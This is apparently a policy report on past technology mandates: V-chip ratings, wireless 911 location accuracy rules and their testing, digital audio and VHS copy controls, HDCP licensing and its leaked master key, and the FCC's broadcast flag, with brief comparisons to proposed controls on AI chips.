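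The V-chip rule still applies after the end of analogue broadcasting. According to the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, digital sets must block programmes by rating, using data in the digital signal. They must also be able to respond to changes in the rating system, so families don't need to buy new sets when a label is added.

In 2019 the FCC's staff recommended that the industry-run board overseeing the ratings carry out spot checks, hold a public meeting each year and publicise its complaints process more. In a notice of 22 April 2026, the FCC (2026) asked whether the board had followed this advice and whether the public knew that the V-chip could block programmes. Of the board's 16 listed members, eight were media companies and four were trade associations that media companies fund. The board received only 11 or 12 relevant messages from the public in 2025 (the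 notice gives both figures). This could mean that parents are satisfied or, equally, that they have never heard of the board.

The notice also asked whether children's programmes with "gender identity themes" should carry a different rating or a description, and this question has dominated the debate. In a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Edward Markey, who wrote the V-chip legislation in the House, accused the FCC of misusing it. *House Dems 'Strongly Oppose' FCC Attempts to 'Censor' Transgender Content* (Winslow, 2026) reports that 68 House Democrats disputed the FCC's authority to prescribe ratings, while 13 Republican state attorneys general wanted a separate system in which viewers could rate programmes. *House Republicans Urge FCC to Require Create LGBTQ+ Content Labels* (Winslow, 2026) reports that 47 House Republicans asked for new labels in July. In a September reply to the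 Democrats, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, defended parents' right to know about such themes, according to *Carr Slams D.C. Democrats Over TV Gender Identity Concerns* (Jacobson, 2026).

The Act's text supports the Democrats on the question of authority. Congress let the FCC write guidelines only if the industry failed to produce an acceptable system within a year, and in 1998 the FCC found the industry's system acceptable. The industry could still add labels voluntarily under political pressure, as it did in 1997 when it added the content letters after critics complained that age ratings gave parents too little information.

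## Locating emergency calls from mobile phones, from 1996

In June 1996, four months after Congress passed the V-chip law, the FCC ordered mobile phone companies to tell emergency dispatchers where their callers were. Unlike the V-chip, phone location works automatically whenever somebody dials 911. Callers also want it to work, so engineers did not have to keep owners from tampering with it. Accuracy was the hard part, and the FCC and the carriers have argued for thirty years about how much to require and how to prove it.

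### Why a mobile call arrived without an address

A landline stays in one building, so when someone dialled 911 from one, the local telephone company could look up the number in its records, pick the right emergency call centre and send the address with the call. About 85% of American 911 services had some form of this "enhanced" 911 by 1996, according to the FCC's *Revision of the Commission's Rules to Ensure Compatibility* (1996).

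A mobile number had no fixed address for a dispatcher to look up. The network could identify the tower handling the call, but a tower can serve a large area, and several may pick up the same phone. Dispatchers had to ask callers where they were, and callers who were lost or unable to speak could not answer. Americans made almost 18 million mobile calls to 911 and similar numbers in 1994. In one survey, 62% of mobile users gave safety as their main reason for buying the phone.

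### A required result and a choice of methods

The FCC specified what carriers had to achieve and left detailed technical standards to industry and public safety bodies. Within 18 months, carriers had to send the caller's number and the location of the tower. Within five years, they had to report latitude and longitude to within 125 metres for 67% of calls. These requirements applied only where a call centre had asked for the data and could use it, and where there was a way to recover the carrier's costs. Many carriers called the technology unproven, but their trade association, CTIA, accepted the five-year schedule in an agreement with public safety groups. Cost estimates ran from $510 million to $7.5 billion, depending on the technology.

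Carriers had two main ways to locate a phone. In a typical network-based method, equipment at several towers compares the times at which a phone's signal arrives and calculates the phone's position from the differences. This works with old phones but needs enough towers within range, which rural areas often lack. In a handset-based method, the phone contains a satellite receiver. This is usually more accurate outdoors, but it works poorly indoors and helps only customers with a new phone.

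The 1996 rule was neutral between these methods on paper but not in practice. It required carriers to locate all 911 calls in a call centre's area from a fixed date, 1 October 2001. As the FCC later acknowledged, this ruled out the handset approach, because customers replace their phones gradually. In new rules, the FCC (1999) let carriers phase in location-capable phones and set separate standards for the two methods:

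| Method | 67% of calls within | 95% of calls within |
|---|---|---|
| Network-based | 100 metres | 300 metres |
| Handset-based | 50 metres | 150 metres |

FindLaw's *GPS Update* reports that many companies developing satellite positioning took the stricter accuracy standard for handsets as an endorsement of their approach. Setting a looser standard for network methods made some sense, since they could help people with old phones immediately. But it also meant a caller's chance of being found depended on which method the carrier had chosen.

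### What "50 metres for 67% of calls" requires

Suppose an engineer makes 20 test calls from known places, measures how far each reported position is from the true one, and sorts the errors in metres:

6, 9, 11, 14, 18, 21, 24, 27, 30, 33, 37, 41, 44, 48, 63, 75, 90, 120, 145, 2,000

The rule requires 67% of calls to be located within 50 metres, which means at least 14 of the 20. The 14th-smallest error is 48 metres, so the carrier meets this requirement. It must also locate 95% of calls, or 19, within 150 metres, and the 19th-smallest error is 145 metres. The last position is two kilometres out and would send an ambulance to the wrong neighbourhood, but the carrier still complies because the rule puts no limit on the worst 5% of errors.

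The 1996 rule had used a different measure, the root mean square:

√((6² + 9² + … + 2,000²) / 20) ≈ 451 metres

Squaring gives large errors much more weight, so one bad result would have put this carrier far above the 125-metre limit. Percentiles are easier to understand and less sensitive to a single extreme result, but they give a carrier no reason to help the callers who are hardest to find.

### How the duty reached phone and chip makers

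The FCC had considered regulating phones directly by requiring official approval and warning labels, and by setting cut-off dates for making and importing non-compliant models. Carriers and manufacturers unanimously opposed this. The FCC dropped the idea in 1996 because it expected carriers to meet the rule by changing their networks rather than their customers' phones.

That prediction was wrong, but the rule still affected phone makers, in much the same way as CALEA had affected the makers of telephone exchanges. Verizon and Sprint chose satellite positioning. Most Americans bought their phones from their carrier, so a manufacturer that wanted Verizon's business had to supply phones that could determine their own location. Qualcomm, which dominated the supply of chips for those networks, built satellite positioning into its chips. The carriers' purchasing departments enforced the requirement,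 so the FCC did not have to inspect factories or stop shipments. The European Union later put the duty directly on vehicle manufacturers with eCall, its emergency calling system for cars.

A duty that works through purchasing produces uniform hardware only if buyers make the same choices. AT&T, Cingular and T-Mobile ended up using network-based methods to locate callers, so their suppliers could keep selling phones without a satellite receiver.

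### Waivers and the 95% target

Before the rule took full effect, carriers began asking for more time. In 2000 the FCC gave carriers using the handset method another seven months, until October 2001, to start distributing capable phones. By then all the national carriers had asked for waivers, and the FCC had approved individual timetables for most of them.

Carriers using the handset method also had to meet phased targets. The general rule required every new digital phone they activated to be location-capable by the end of 2002, and 95% of their subscribers' phones by the end of 2005. Unlike the television tuner rules, the 95% target covered devices already in use, so carriers had to persuade customers to give up phones that still worked, including old ones kept in the car for emergencies. Carriers could offer these customers cheap replacements, which television makers had no reason to do.

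Sprint Nextel, Alltel and US Cellular missed the target. The FCC refused them more time, and in August 2007 it proposed fines totalling about $2.8 million. Sprint Nextel blamed part of its shortfall on a software fault in Motorola phones, but the FCC held the carrier responsible. The fines were small for Sprint Nextel, which had annual revenue of about $40 billion. They came almost two years after the deadline and eleven years after the original order.

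### Averages that hid bad areas

The early rules let carriers average their results over large areas, so good performance in one state could make up for failure in another. In November 2007 the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* required carriers to meet the standard within the area of each call centre. Carriers challenged the order, and a federal appeals court suspended it in 2008.

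The FCC tried again in 2010 and let carriers measure accuracy by county or by call-centre area. According to APCO International's *FCC Accuracy Requirements for Wireless Carriers*, a summary from an association of emergency communications officials, carriers had eight years to meet the final standard. Those using handset methods could exclude up to 15% of counties where heavy forest blocked the signal, and those using network methods could exclude places where triangulation was technically impossible. Carriers can do little about forest cover, but the exemptions also covered some of the places where a lost caller would most need help.

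The FCC then decided to retire the looser accuracy standard for network-based location. RCR Wireless News' *FCC to sunset network-based accuracy rules for 911 service* reports that new networks would have to meet the handset-based standard, although carriers could still use either method to locate callers. By then, 69% of 911 calls came from mobile phones.

### Location that customers wanted

Customer demand, as well as the mandate, led phone makers to add satellite receivers. Apple's first iPhone, sold in the United States through AT&T in 2007, had no receiver, and AT&T could meet the 911 rule through its network. Apple added one the following year, although the rule still did not require AT&T's suppliers to include it. Customers wanted maps and directions, and app developers soon found other uses for location.

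Commercial services then also improved emergency location. Apple and Google combine satellite signals with maps of Wi-Fi networks and readings from the phone's sensors, which helps locate phones indoors. The FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025), a proposal for stricter rules, reports that carriers used these hybrid methods for 17% of 911 calls in 2017 and about 80% in 2022.

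The best argument for the FCC's approach is that a performance standard let carriers adopt each improvement as it arrived. A design standard written in 1996 would probably have required equipment on towers, and the FCC would have had to amend it for satellite receivers and again for Wi-Fi. The mandate put receivers in Verizon's and Sprint's phones before most customers had much use for them, and it made carriers send callers' locations to dispatchers, which a mapping app would not have done. But commercial demand did more to put location technology in every phone and to improve it afterwards.

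### Indoor calls and the three-metre standard

Carriers had been testing accuracy outdoors, while more and more households were giving up landlines and calling 911 from inside on a mobile. In 2015 the FCC therefore adopted rules that covered indoor calls. Within two years, carriers had to provide either a position within 50 metres or a "dispatchable location", meaning a street address with a flat or room number, for 40% of calls. The required share rose to 50% after three years and eventually to 80%. The first targets were lower than the old 67%, but they included the indoor calls that earlier tests had left out.

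To produce dispatchable locations, carriers planned a national database of Wi-Fi access points and beacons with known addresses. They abandoned it in February 2020, citing trouble with testing and a lack of outside participants. Carriers could make demands of their phone suppliers, but they had no similar leverage over outside owners of Wi-Fi equipment.

A position on a map is also little help in finding a caller in a tower block. In 1996 the FCC thought a caller's height would rarely matter outside the centres of major cities. By 2015 it wanted carriers to report height in the largest markets, but it put off setting the required accuracy until after tests. Many phones can estimate height with a pressure sensor, because air pressure falls with height. RCR Wireless News' *What is Z-axis location information for wireless 911 calls?* describes tests in which one company's system estimated height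 to within 1.8 metres for 80% of calls, and another's to within 4.8 metres. CTIA proposed a standard of 5 metres for 80% of calls. The FCC chose 3 metres, roughly the height of one storey, but applied it only to phones that could measure height.

In 2020 AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon asked for a weaker standard or more time. The FCC refused and kept the first deadline of April 2021 for the 25 largest markets. The pandemic then stopped testing inside buildings, and the three carriers asked for waivers. In June 2021 they settled with the FCC, each agreeing to pay $100,000, start sending height data nationwide within a week and meet the 3-metre standard by April 2022. The one-week deadline suggests that much of the technology was already in place but its accuracy had not been proven. DISH, a newer carrier, also paid $100,000 in 2024 after launching services in large markets without vertical location.

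### How the carriers passed the vertical test

Testing every phone in every tall building would be impossible, so the industry runs a shared test bed. An independent administrator oversees test calls in dense urban, urban, suburban and rural areas. A carrier can rely on the results if it uses the same technology in its network. Apple's and Google's systems went through testing between December 2021 and May 2022, and in June 2022 the three carriers certified that they had met the standard.

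To reach a single figure, they weighted the results by the share of live 911 calls that came from each kind of area. Most calls came from suburbs. Suppose a system is accurate enough on 90% of suburban test calls but only 60% of city ones, and that suburbs account for 80% of live calls:

(0.80 × 90%) + (0.20 × 60%) = 84%

The system passes an 80% standard even though it fails in the places with the most tall buildings. The real results may have been better, but outsiders cannot check because the reports are confidential. The carriers also combined Apple's and Google's results, so one system could have made up for weaknesses in the other. They broke no rule, since the industry's test standard prescribed the weighting and the FCC accepts that its current rules may allow it. The statewide averages had the same problem. A regulator that set an accuracy standard for locating AI chips would need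 to decide early which places a vendor may average together.

Even height data that passes the test can be hard for call centres to use. Carriers report height above an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface. To get height above the ground, someone has to subtract the height of the local terrain, measured from the same ellipsoid. If a phone is at 42 metres and the ground is at 12 metres, the caller is 30 metres up, or about ten storeys. APCO told the FCC that few call centres have the resources even to explore how to use the raw figure. A dispatchable location would avoid this calculation, but carriers supplied one for only about 0.9% of calls in 2023 and part of 2024.

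### Proposals and rules in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the FCC proposed to fix several of these problems. Each technology would have to meet the 3-metre standard in each of the four kinds of area. Carriers would have to report height above ground as well as height above the ellipsoid. Public safety groups could see detailed test results and challenge them. The FCC appears not to have issued a final rule by December 2026, though in September the FCC (2026) circulated a draft inquiry into its whole 911 framework.

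The 2025 proposal also raised the question of who should be responsible. Communications Daily's *Public Safety FNPRMs Saw Changes of Note Before Commissioner Approval* (2025) reports that the final version added questions about the role of device manufacturers and cable companies, and about how much of the information those companies control is visible to carriers. The legal duty still falls on carriers, but Apple and Google now supply the location for most calls. A carrier could refuse to stock a phone without a satellite receiver in 2001, but would now find it much harder to refuse to sell iPhones if Apple's test results were unsatisfactory.

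Carriers still set some conditions for phone manufacturers. The FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2026), an order of 27 May, lets T-Mobile use Europe's Galileo satellites alongside American GPS to locate 911 callers. T-Mobile said it would require manufacturers to make phones able to stop using Galileo if it caused interference. It certified that its own laboratory tests had found no such interference. The FCC can ask for the test data but did not require T-Mobile to submit them.

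## Copy protection by statute and by private licence: from digital audio recorders to HDCP

Film studios can make demands of device manufacturers because they own films that people want to watch, much as mobile carriers could make demands of phone manufacturers because they bought so many phones. Since 2000 the studios have used this leverage to get one encryption system, High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), into nearly every disc player, streaming box and television, through a private licence rather than a law. The music and film industries had tried legislation first. Congress required copy controls in digital audio recorders in 1992 and in video cassette recorders in 1998, but in both cases buyers soon moved to products that the law did not cover.

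### The Audio Home Recording Act and the computer exemption

A copy of a cassette tape sounds worse than the tape it was made from, but a digital recorder can make copies as good as the original. When digital tape recorders reached American shops in 1990, songwriters and music publishers sued Sony. The music and electronics industries then negotiated a compromise, which Congress passed as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

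The Act bans importing, making or distributing a digital audio recorder without the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. Under this system, a recorder that copies a protected CD adds a mark to the copy, and other recorders refuse to copy anything with the mark. The owner of a CD can make any number of copies, but nobody can copy those copies. Manufacturers also had to pay the music industry a 2% royalty on the price they charged for each recorder. In return, the Act protected consumers from lawsuits over private copying.

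The Act covered only devices whose makers designed or marketed the recording function mainly for copying digital music. Its definition of a music recording also excluded any object that stores computer programs, so a song on a hard drive did not count. The computer industry wanted no copy controls in PCs and would probably have fought the Act without this exemption.

In 1998 Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a portable player that *Digital Music Wars* (2000) compares to a Sony Walkman. Owners copied songs from CDs to a computer, compressed them into MP3 files and transferred them to the Rio. The Recording Industry Association of America sued because the Rio lacked the copy management system. According to Internet Library, the trial judge thought the Act applied but refused to stop sales, since the royalty could make up for any harm.

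The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the Act did not apply to the Rio, because it copied music only from a hard drive. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, Judge O'Scannlain (1999) accepted that a manufacturer might escape the Act by passing music through a computer, but concluded that Congress had created this loophole on purpose.

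LSD.law's *Recording Industry v. Diamond Multimedia Systems* credits the ruling with legitimising early MP3 players. Apple's iPod, launched two years later, also took its music from a computer. People who wanted digital copies bought MP3 players and PCs with CD burners, while digital tape never became popular in homes. The copy management rule is still in force, but it applies to machines that few people buy.

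A wider definition might not have made the Act effective. MP3 files made from CDs normally carried no copying mark, so Congress would have had to regulate the software that made them, on every PC in the country. But the Act was unusually easy to avoid because its definition depended on what a device was for and where its music came from. Rules for AI chips usually define the product by its performance, which a maker cannot change just by marketing the chip differently.

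### Section 1201(k) and the video recorder

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 mainly bans tools for breaking copy protection. It generally does not require electronics makers to build products that respond to any particular protection technology. An exception is section 1201(k), which requires analogue video cassette recorders to respond to "automatic gain control copy control technology", a technique that the company Macrovision had developed and patented.

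Macrovision's technique added pulses to the video signal. The pulses did not affect the picture on a television, but they caused a recorder to adjust the strength of the signal incorrectly, so the copy came out distorted. Some recorders had no circuit that reacted to the pulses, so the technique did not work on them.

From April 2000, 18 months after the Act passed, the resulting rule banned making, importing or selling new VHS recorders that did not respond to the copy-control technology (U.S. Code, 2011). The rule would cover Beta recorders, by then nearly extinct, only once Americans bought 1,000 of them in a year. Congress exempted professional and second-hand machines. It also barred studios from using the technology to stop people recording ordinary broadcasts, though they could use it on rented tapes and pay-per-view films.

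Section 1201(k) set an extremely narrow design standard. It was easy to meet because most VHS recorders already reacted to the pulses, but it covered only analogue cassette recorders, just as DVDs were replacing tapes. It did not apply to the first digital video recorders for the home, which went on sale in 1999. The FCC later tried to make digital television receivers obey a copying signal called the broadcast flag, but by then the studios had found another way to bind manufacturers.

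### How a player recognises a licensed screen

A film on a disc is encrypted, but the player has to decrypt it before it can send a picture to the television. Without further protection, somebody could connect a recorder to the cable and capture a perfect copy. HDCP encrypts the video again before it travels over the cable. Intel developed HDCP and licenses it through a wholly owned subsidiary, Digital Content Protection.

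Before sending protected video, the player and the screen carry out a "handshake" to agree on a secret key. In the original version of HDCP, each device has a list of secret numbers and a public rule for adding some of them up. The licensor issues both. Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (2006), a post from the university's technology policy centre, gives a simplified example with four secret numbers instead of the real forty:

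| Device | Secret numbers | Public rule |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 26, 19, 12, 7 | Add the first and second |
| Screen | 13, 13, 22, 5 | Add the second and fourth |

The devices exchange rules but keep their numbers secret. Each then applies the other's rule to its own numbers:

player: 19 + 7 = 26

screen: 13 + 13 = 26

Both arrive at 26, which becomes their shared key. Someone listening on the cable learns the two rules but can't calculate the key without one device's secret numbers. In the real system, each number has about 17 digits.

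The totals match because the licensor calculates every device's secret numbers from a single master key and that device's public rule. The maker of an unlicensed screen can invent a rule, but it cannot calculate the matching secret numbers without the master key. If it guesses the numbers, the screen's total will differ from the player's and the screen will not be able to decrypt the picture.

### What a manufacturer agrees to

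To get working keys, a manufacturer has to sign Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024). It costs $15,000 a year, plus $3,000 for 10,000 sets of keys or $15,000 for a million. At one set per screen, a company that makes a million screens a year pays

($15,000 + $15,000) / 1,000,000 = 3 cents per screen

while one that makes 10,000 pays

($15,000 + $3,000) / 10,000 = $1.80 per screen.

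The fee is trivial for a large television maker and noticeable for a small one.

The licence has two sets of technical rules. The compliance rules cover what a product may do with decrypted video. A screen may hold it briefly to process the picture but may not copy it or send it out in analogue form. A device that passes video on to another, such as a home cinema receiver, must encrypt it again with HDCP or use another method the licensor has approved.

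Under the robustness rules against tampering, a product must not let anyone turn off the protection with a switch, through a service menu or by cutting a wire. Manufacturers must store keys where nobody can reasonably read them, for example inside a chip. The licence sets the required level of protection by listing the tools an attacker might use. Screwdrivers, soldering irons and widely available debugging software must not be enough to defeat the protection, and professional equipment such as a logic analyser must be able to do so only "with difficulty". If new tools make a design unsafe, a manufacturer that knows about them has 18 months to stop distributing products that use the design.

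Manufacturers check their own products. The licence includes a checklist, and Digital Content Protection's *A Note about Licensing and Compliance* "strongly recommends" testing each model before release. The licensor can buy products in shops and examine them. Studios can ask a manufacturer to submit details of a suspect design to an independent expert, but the manufacturer may refuse.

Manufacturers certify their own products, as makers of electronic logging devices for American trucks do, but the penalties are heavier. For a serious breach of the technical rules, a manufacturer must pay the licensor its profits on the products involved, subject to a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $8 million, and could also lose its licence. The manufacturer's customers have little reason to want the protection either to work well or to fail unnoticed, so the main pressure for compliance comes from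 the studios.

### Revocation and the studios' rights

The licensor can also revoke individual devices. Each device's public rule serves as its identifying number, and the licensor adds the numbers of revoked devices to a list that studios distribute with new discs and broadcasts. A player that has received the list can then refuse to send protected video to those devices.

The licensor may revoke a device's keys only if someone has copied them into another device, if they have been stolen or made public, or if a court, the US National Security Agency or another competent authority orders it. It may not revoke them just because a model breaks the rules, which protects people who bought the model in good faith. The manufacturer normally gets 15 business days' notice and can demand arbitration, but the device's owner has no right to take part. If a revocation was wrong, the licensor can reverse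 it or pay up to $25 per device, but its total liability cannot exceed one year's fee, or $15,000.

Studios that sign their own agreement with the licensor gain direct rights against manufacturers, so Warner Bros. could sue a television maker it had never dealt with. These studios can request revocations and ask a court to stop the manufacture and sale of products that seriously breach the technical rules. The losing side may have to pay up to $1 million of the other's legal fees.

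### How the licence became nearly universal

Nobody has to sign the HDCP licence. A company can lawfully sell a screen without HDCP, but the screen will not show most commercial films at full quality.

The pressure to use HDCP begins with the studios. Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros.'s *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015), from a lawsuit discussed below, states that Warner Bros. requires HDCP in many of its licences for pay-per-view, video-on-demand and other premium services. A streaming company that wants those films has to pass the requirement on to the devices that run its service.

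Blu-ray films are similarly protected by an encryption system called AACS, and a player needs keys to decrypt them. Under the *AACS1 Adopter Agreement* (2022), manufacturers can get those keys only from the licensing body, AACS LA, or with its permission. AACS LA's *AACS Content Provider Agreement* (2021) refers to a list of authorised digital outputs that includes HDCP. The disc licence also phased out analogue connections. Players made after 2010 could send only standard-definition pictures through them, and players made after 2013 could not send any AACS-protected video that way. Televisions without HDCP therefore could no longer use an analogue connection to get high-definition films from new players.

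The player then enforces the requirement by not sending a full-quality picture to a screen that fails the handshake. The licences depend on each other. The HDCP licence does not require a player to act on a revoked screen, but it includes a warning that licences for other technologies in the player may. It also requires the player's HDCP circuits to report whether encryption is working, so that the disc or streaming software can release or withhold the film accordingly.

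By 2015 the licensor had more than 550 licensees worldwide, including electronics companies and studios. Because a factory in China or South Korea needed the same keys as one in California, the licence could cover all of those manufacturers, which no single country's law could have done. HDMI, the usual connector between players and televisions, has a separate licence that also encourages HDCP. Symmetry Electronics' *What are the licensing costs associated with HDMI* reports that the royalty on a product with the HDMI logo falls from five cents to four if the product includes HDCP. The film catalogue was a far stronger incentive than this discount. Microsoft later had comparable leverage over PC makers, who needed Windows.

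### The disclosure of the master key

HDCP's security was weak long before manufacturers finished adopting it. In 2001 five researchers published a paper showing that the original design could fail completely if the secrets of a modest number of devices became known. The paper did not seem to have changed Hollywood's plans, according to Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006).

In September 2010 somebody posted the HDCP master key online. Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* dates Intel's confirmation to 16 September. Anyone with the master key could create valid keys for an unlicensed device, just as the licensor did for licensed ones. Revocation was no longer much use, because a pirate whose keys were revoked could make new ones.

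An Intel spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said that several hundred licensees would continue to use HDCP, and that the DMCA provided remedies against anyone who sold a device exploiting the key. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, quoted a report that the main threat came from unlicensed hardware makers, because HDCP was thought to need custom hardware. Hardware makers are easier to sue than people who share free software.

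Intel was right that licensed manufacturers would keep using HDCP, because they still needed to satisfy the studios and large companies did not want to risk their licences. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* called HDCP "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned" but expected mainstream manufacturers to carry on as before, because HDCP had always been "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market".

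### Lawsuits against companies outside the licence

The HDCP agreement bound only the companies that signed it. To act against other companies, the licensor relied on a statute, section 1201 of the DMCA, which forbids making, importing or selling products designed mainly to get around copy protection.

On 31 December 2015 Warner Bros. and Digital Content Protection, which licenses HDCP, sued LegendSky, a Chinese company that sold devices called HDFury. They alleged that the devices removed HDCP from a signal so that people could watch and copy protected video on unlicensed equipment. Copies of 4K films and series from streaming services had begun to appear online shortly before the suit.

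LegendSky replied that its devices did not remove HDCP but converted the newest version to an older one, which it considered legal. TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sued Over Defamatory 4K Piracy Claims* reports that LegendSky countersued for defamation and monopolisation. The parties settled. According to TechRaptor, LegendSky withdrew some of its converters, but the 4K devices that had prompted the lawsuit stayed on sale. Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* (2016) reports that another seller, Ace Deal, agreed to pay that sum and stop selling such devices.

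These lawsuits could make trade in the devices more expensive, but they came only after the devices were on sale, and they were harder to pursue against sellers with few American assets. Nobody inspects living rooms for such devices, whereas tachograph inspectors can stop a truck and look for a manipulation device.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has challenged section 1201 as a restriction on free speech, in a case that centred on HDCP. Hudson Institute's *EFF Dealt Another Blow in Attempt to Strike Down Section 1201*, which favours the law, reports that a federal district court sided with the government. An appeals court rejected the broader challenge in 2024.

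### Newer versions and the position in 2026

The licensor could not repair the original HDCP without cutting off the millions of televisions that used it, so it added a second system. In HDCP 2, each screen has a certificate signed by the licensor, and the devices use standard public-key encryption to agree on a key. The player also checks that the screen is nearby by timing its reply to a random challenge. The proposed location checks for AI chips rely on the same principle. Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012), a security researcher's account of flaws in version 2.1, mentions a problem with HDCP's distance check and another with the secrecy of the key. The licensor responded with version 2.2.

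Studios then required HDCP 2.2 for 4K films. By the end of 2015 it was the only widely adopted protection for sending them to a screen. Some people had already bought 4K televisions that supported only older versions and so could not show protected 4K video. The licence guarantees manufacturers that a change will not stop older licensed products from working with newer ones, but it does not require studios to let older products receive their highest-quality video.

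Both systems are still in use. In July 2026 Digital Content Protection offered agreements for HDCP 1 and HDCP 2 on its *Licensing* page, sixteen years after the first version's master key became public. American courts still enforce private licences of this kind. HDMI LA, which licenses the HDMI connector, announced that on 31 December 2025 a federal court had found the chipmaker Availink in breach of its HDMI licence and dismissed Availink's antitrust counterclaims. The dispute ended in a $14 million settlement.

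### Objections to the private mandate

One objection is that the HDCP licensor regulates an industry without a regulator's duties. The FCC had to publish its television tuner rules, answer comments and defend its reasoning in court. The HDCP licensor can change its technical rules on 12 to 18 months' notice to manufacturers. After ten years it can end any manufacturer's licence on six months' notice without giving a reason, even though a television maker would struggle to stay in business without HDCP. Congress stopped studios from using Macrovision's technology on ordinary broadcasts, but the HDCP licence doesn't limit the kinds of video studios may protect.

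The licence restrains the licensor in some ways. Rule changes may not materially raise the cost or complexity of HDCP, and manufacturers can enforce their contract in court. The fees are modest, and manufacturers may not use the keys to identify or track people. These terms mostly protect companies, though. Viewers are not parties to the licence and have no say in the rules, even though their televisions can lose access to films.

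Viewers also bear most of the burden of incompatibility. A handshake can fail between two licensed devices, and Princeton CITP's post on the leak called this the main practical effect of HDCP. Techdirt's *Warner Brothers, Intel Begin Futile Legal Assault To Defend Ultra HD* (2016) complained that version 2.2 made people buy new home cinema equipment that they might not need. No encryption system lasts for ever, and the studios would have been foolish to protect a new format with one whose master key was public. That justifies replacing HDCP 1, but it does not explain why customers should pay for the replacement.

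The most serious objection to HDCP is that copying continued. Techdirt's *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key Is Out* argued that HDCP only inconveniences paying customers, because one motivated person can make the first copy of a film and everyone else can then download it. Defenders can answer that HDCP stops mainstream companies from selling a recorder that copies any film at the press of a button, as video recorders once did with broadcasts, and that it was never meant to stop professional pirates. That answer is plausible, and such recorders are rare in ordinary shops, but nobody knows how many people would have used one when they could download the film instead.

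AI chips differ from films here because a smuggled chip can't be copied and shared the way a film can. A method of defeating the chips' security features might spread as easily as a film, but each buyer would still need a chip to use it on.

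## The broadcast flag and the limits of a regulator's authority

HDCP depends on films being encrypted before they reach the player, but American television stations broadcast without encryption, so anyone could build a receiver without signing a licence. Because the studios had nothing to withhold from a manufacturer that ignored them, they turned to the FCC. In 2003 it ordered manufacturers to make digital receivers obey the broadcast flag, a marker in the signal that would limit where a receiver could send a programme. A federal court struck down the order eight weeks before it took effect, because Congress had never given the FCC power over what a receiver does with a programme after receiving it.

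### How the flag would have worked

Every digital receiver contains a demodulator, which turns the radio signal back into digital data. The FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003) required new demodulators to check for the flag. If a station chose to include it, the device could output the programme digitally only by methods that guarded against mass redistribution. Viewers could still make copies for themselves but could not put them on the internet.

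Encryption would have been more reliable, but it would have made every digital receiver already sold useless, as TV Tech's *The interactive PDNE* points out. A flag let those receivers keep working, though they would ignore it. Because the signal stayed unencrypted, the protection depended on every new receiver complying, and a single popular model that did not comply could have been used to put copies on the internet.

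The FCC therefore wrote the mandate broadly, including tuners for computers and demodulators sold as separate parts. A company selling a demodulator had to get a written promise from the buyer either to build it into a compliant product or to sell it only to someone who had made the same promise. Digital recorders and computers without a built-in digital tuner were exempt, according to TV Tech's *FCC Adopts Anti-Piracy Protection For DTV* (2003). The deadline was 1 July 2005, about 20 months after the order.

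The FCC also had to decide which protection methods were good enough. The studios wanted a scheme called 5C, from Sony, Intel, Hitachi, Matsushita and Toshiba. TV Tech's *FCC Approves Broadcast Flag* reports that 5C would have blocked all transmission of flagged programmes over internet connections, and that Philips and others objected because it would shut out less restrictive rivals. The FCC instead let any company certify that its own technology was suitable. The public could then object, and the FCC would decide. In August 2004 it approved 13 technologies, including HDCP and, over the studios' opposition, a TiVo system for copying recordings to a viewer's other devices. The process was more open than a private licence, but a company with a new way to record or share television still had to ask the government first.

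### The case for the flag and the case against it

Studios and broadcasters argued that without protection the best programmes would move to pay television, leaving worse ones for people who relied on an aerial. The FCC agreed, although it conceded that the threat of mass copying was "not imminent". Large video files were still slow to send over most home connections.

Thousands of people wrote to the FCC to oppose the flag. Critics said it would raise the price of equipment, discourage new products and fail to stop determined copiers. Two commissioners dissented in part because stations could flag news or public domain material, which nobody had a copyright reason to protect. Commissioner Abernathy voted for the order but acknowledged the fear that studios would gain too much control over the choice of technology (*Separate Statement of Commissioner Kathleen Q. Abernathy*, 2003).

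Developers of open-source receivers had a more basic problem, because the order required products to resist tampering by their owners, and open-source software lets anyone read and change the code. A hobbyist's program that turned a computer into a television could not be both open source and compliant. The effect on other products might also have been large. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commissions*, a summary of the challengers' argument, lists DVD recorders, iPods and mobile phones among the devices whose design the rule would influence.

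Later events did not support the main argument for the flag. The rule never took effect, yet the networks kept broadcasting their most popular programmes in high definition. Their advertising income depended on large audiences, which gave them a strong reason not to carry out their threat to stop.

### How a Spanish course got the case into court

Nine library and consumer organisations challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit. They first had to show standing, meaning that the rule would injure at least one of their members in a specific way. General worries about technology or fair use were not enough. In March 2005 the judges asked for more evidence, and the challengers sent 13 sworn statements.

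To sue, the library groups needed to show that the broadcast flag would probably harm at least one of their members. A librarian at North Carolina State University described helping a professor put short clips of a Univision talk show online, behind a password, for a distance-learning Spanish course. Nobody disputed that this was lawful, and the D.C. Circuit found a substantial probability that the flag would prevent it. The film studios' association argued that any harm would come from manufacturers, who might later win approval for devices that allowed such uses. The court called this argument "specious" because the order would probably stop the libraries from sharing clips they could otherwise share.

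### Why the FCC lacked the power

The FCC could not point to any statute about copying or redistribution. It relied on ancillary jurisdiction, an implied power to make rules that help it carry out the duties Congress has given it. A rule based on this power has to meet two conditions:

- its subject falls within the FCC's general authority over interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio
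- the rule is reasonably ancillary to the FCC's effective performance of its statutory responsibilities

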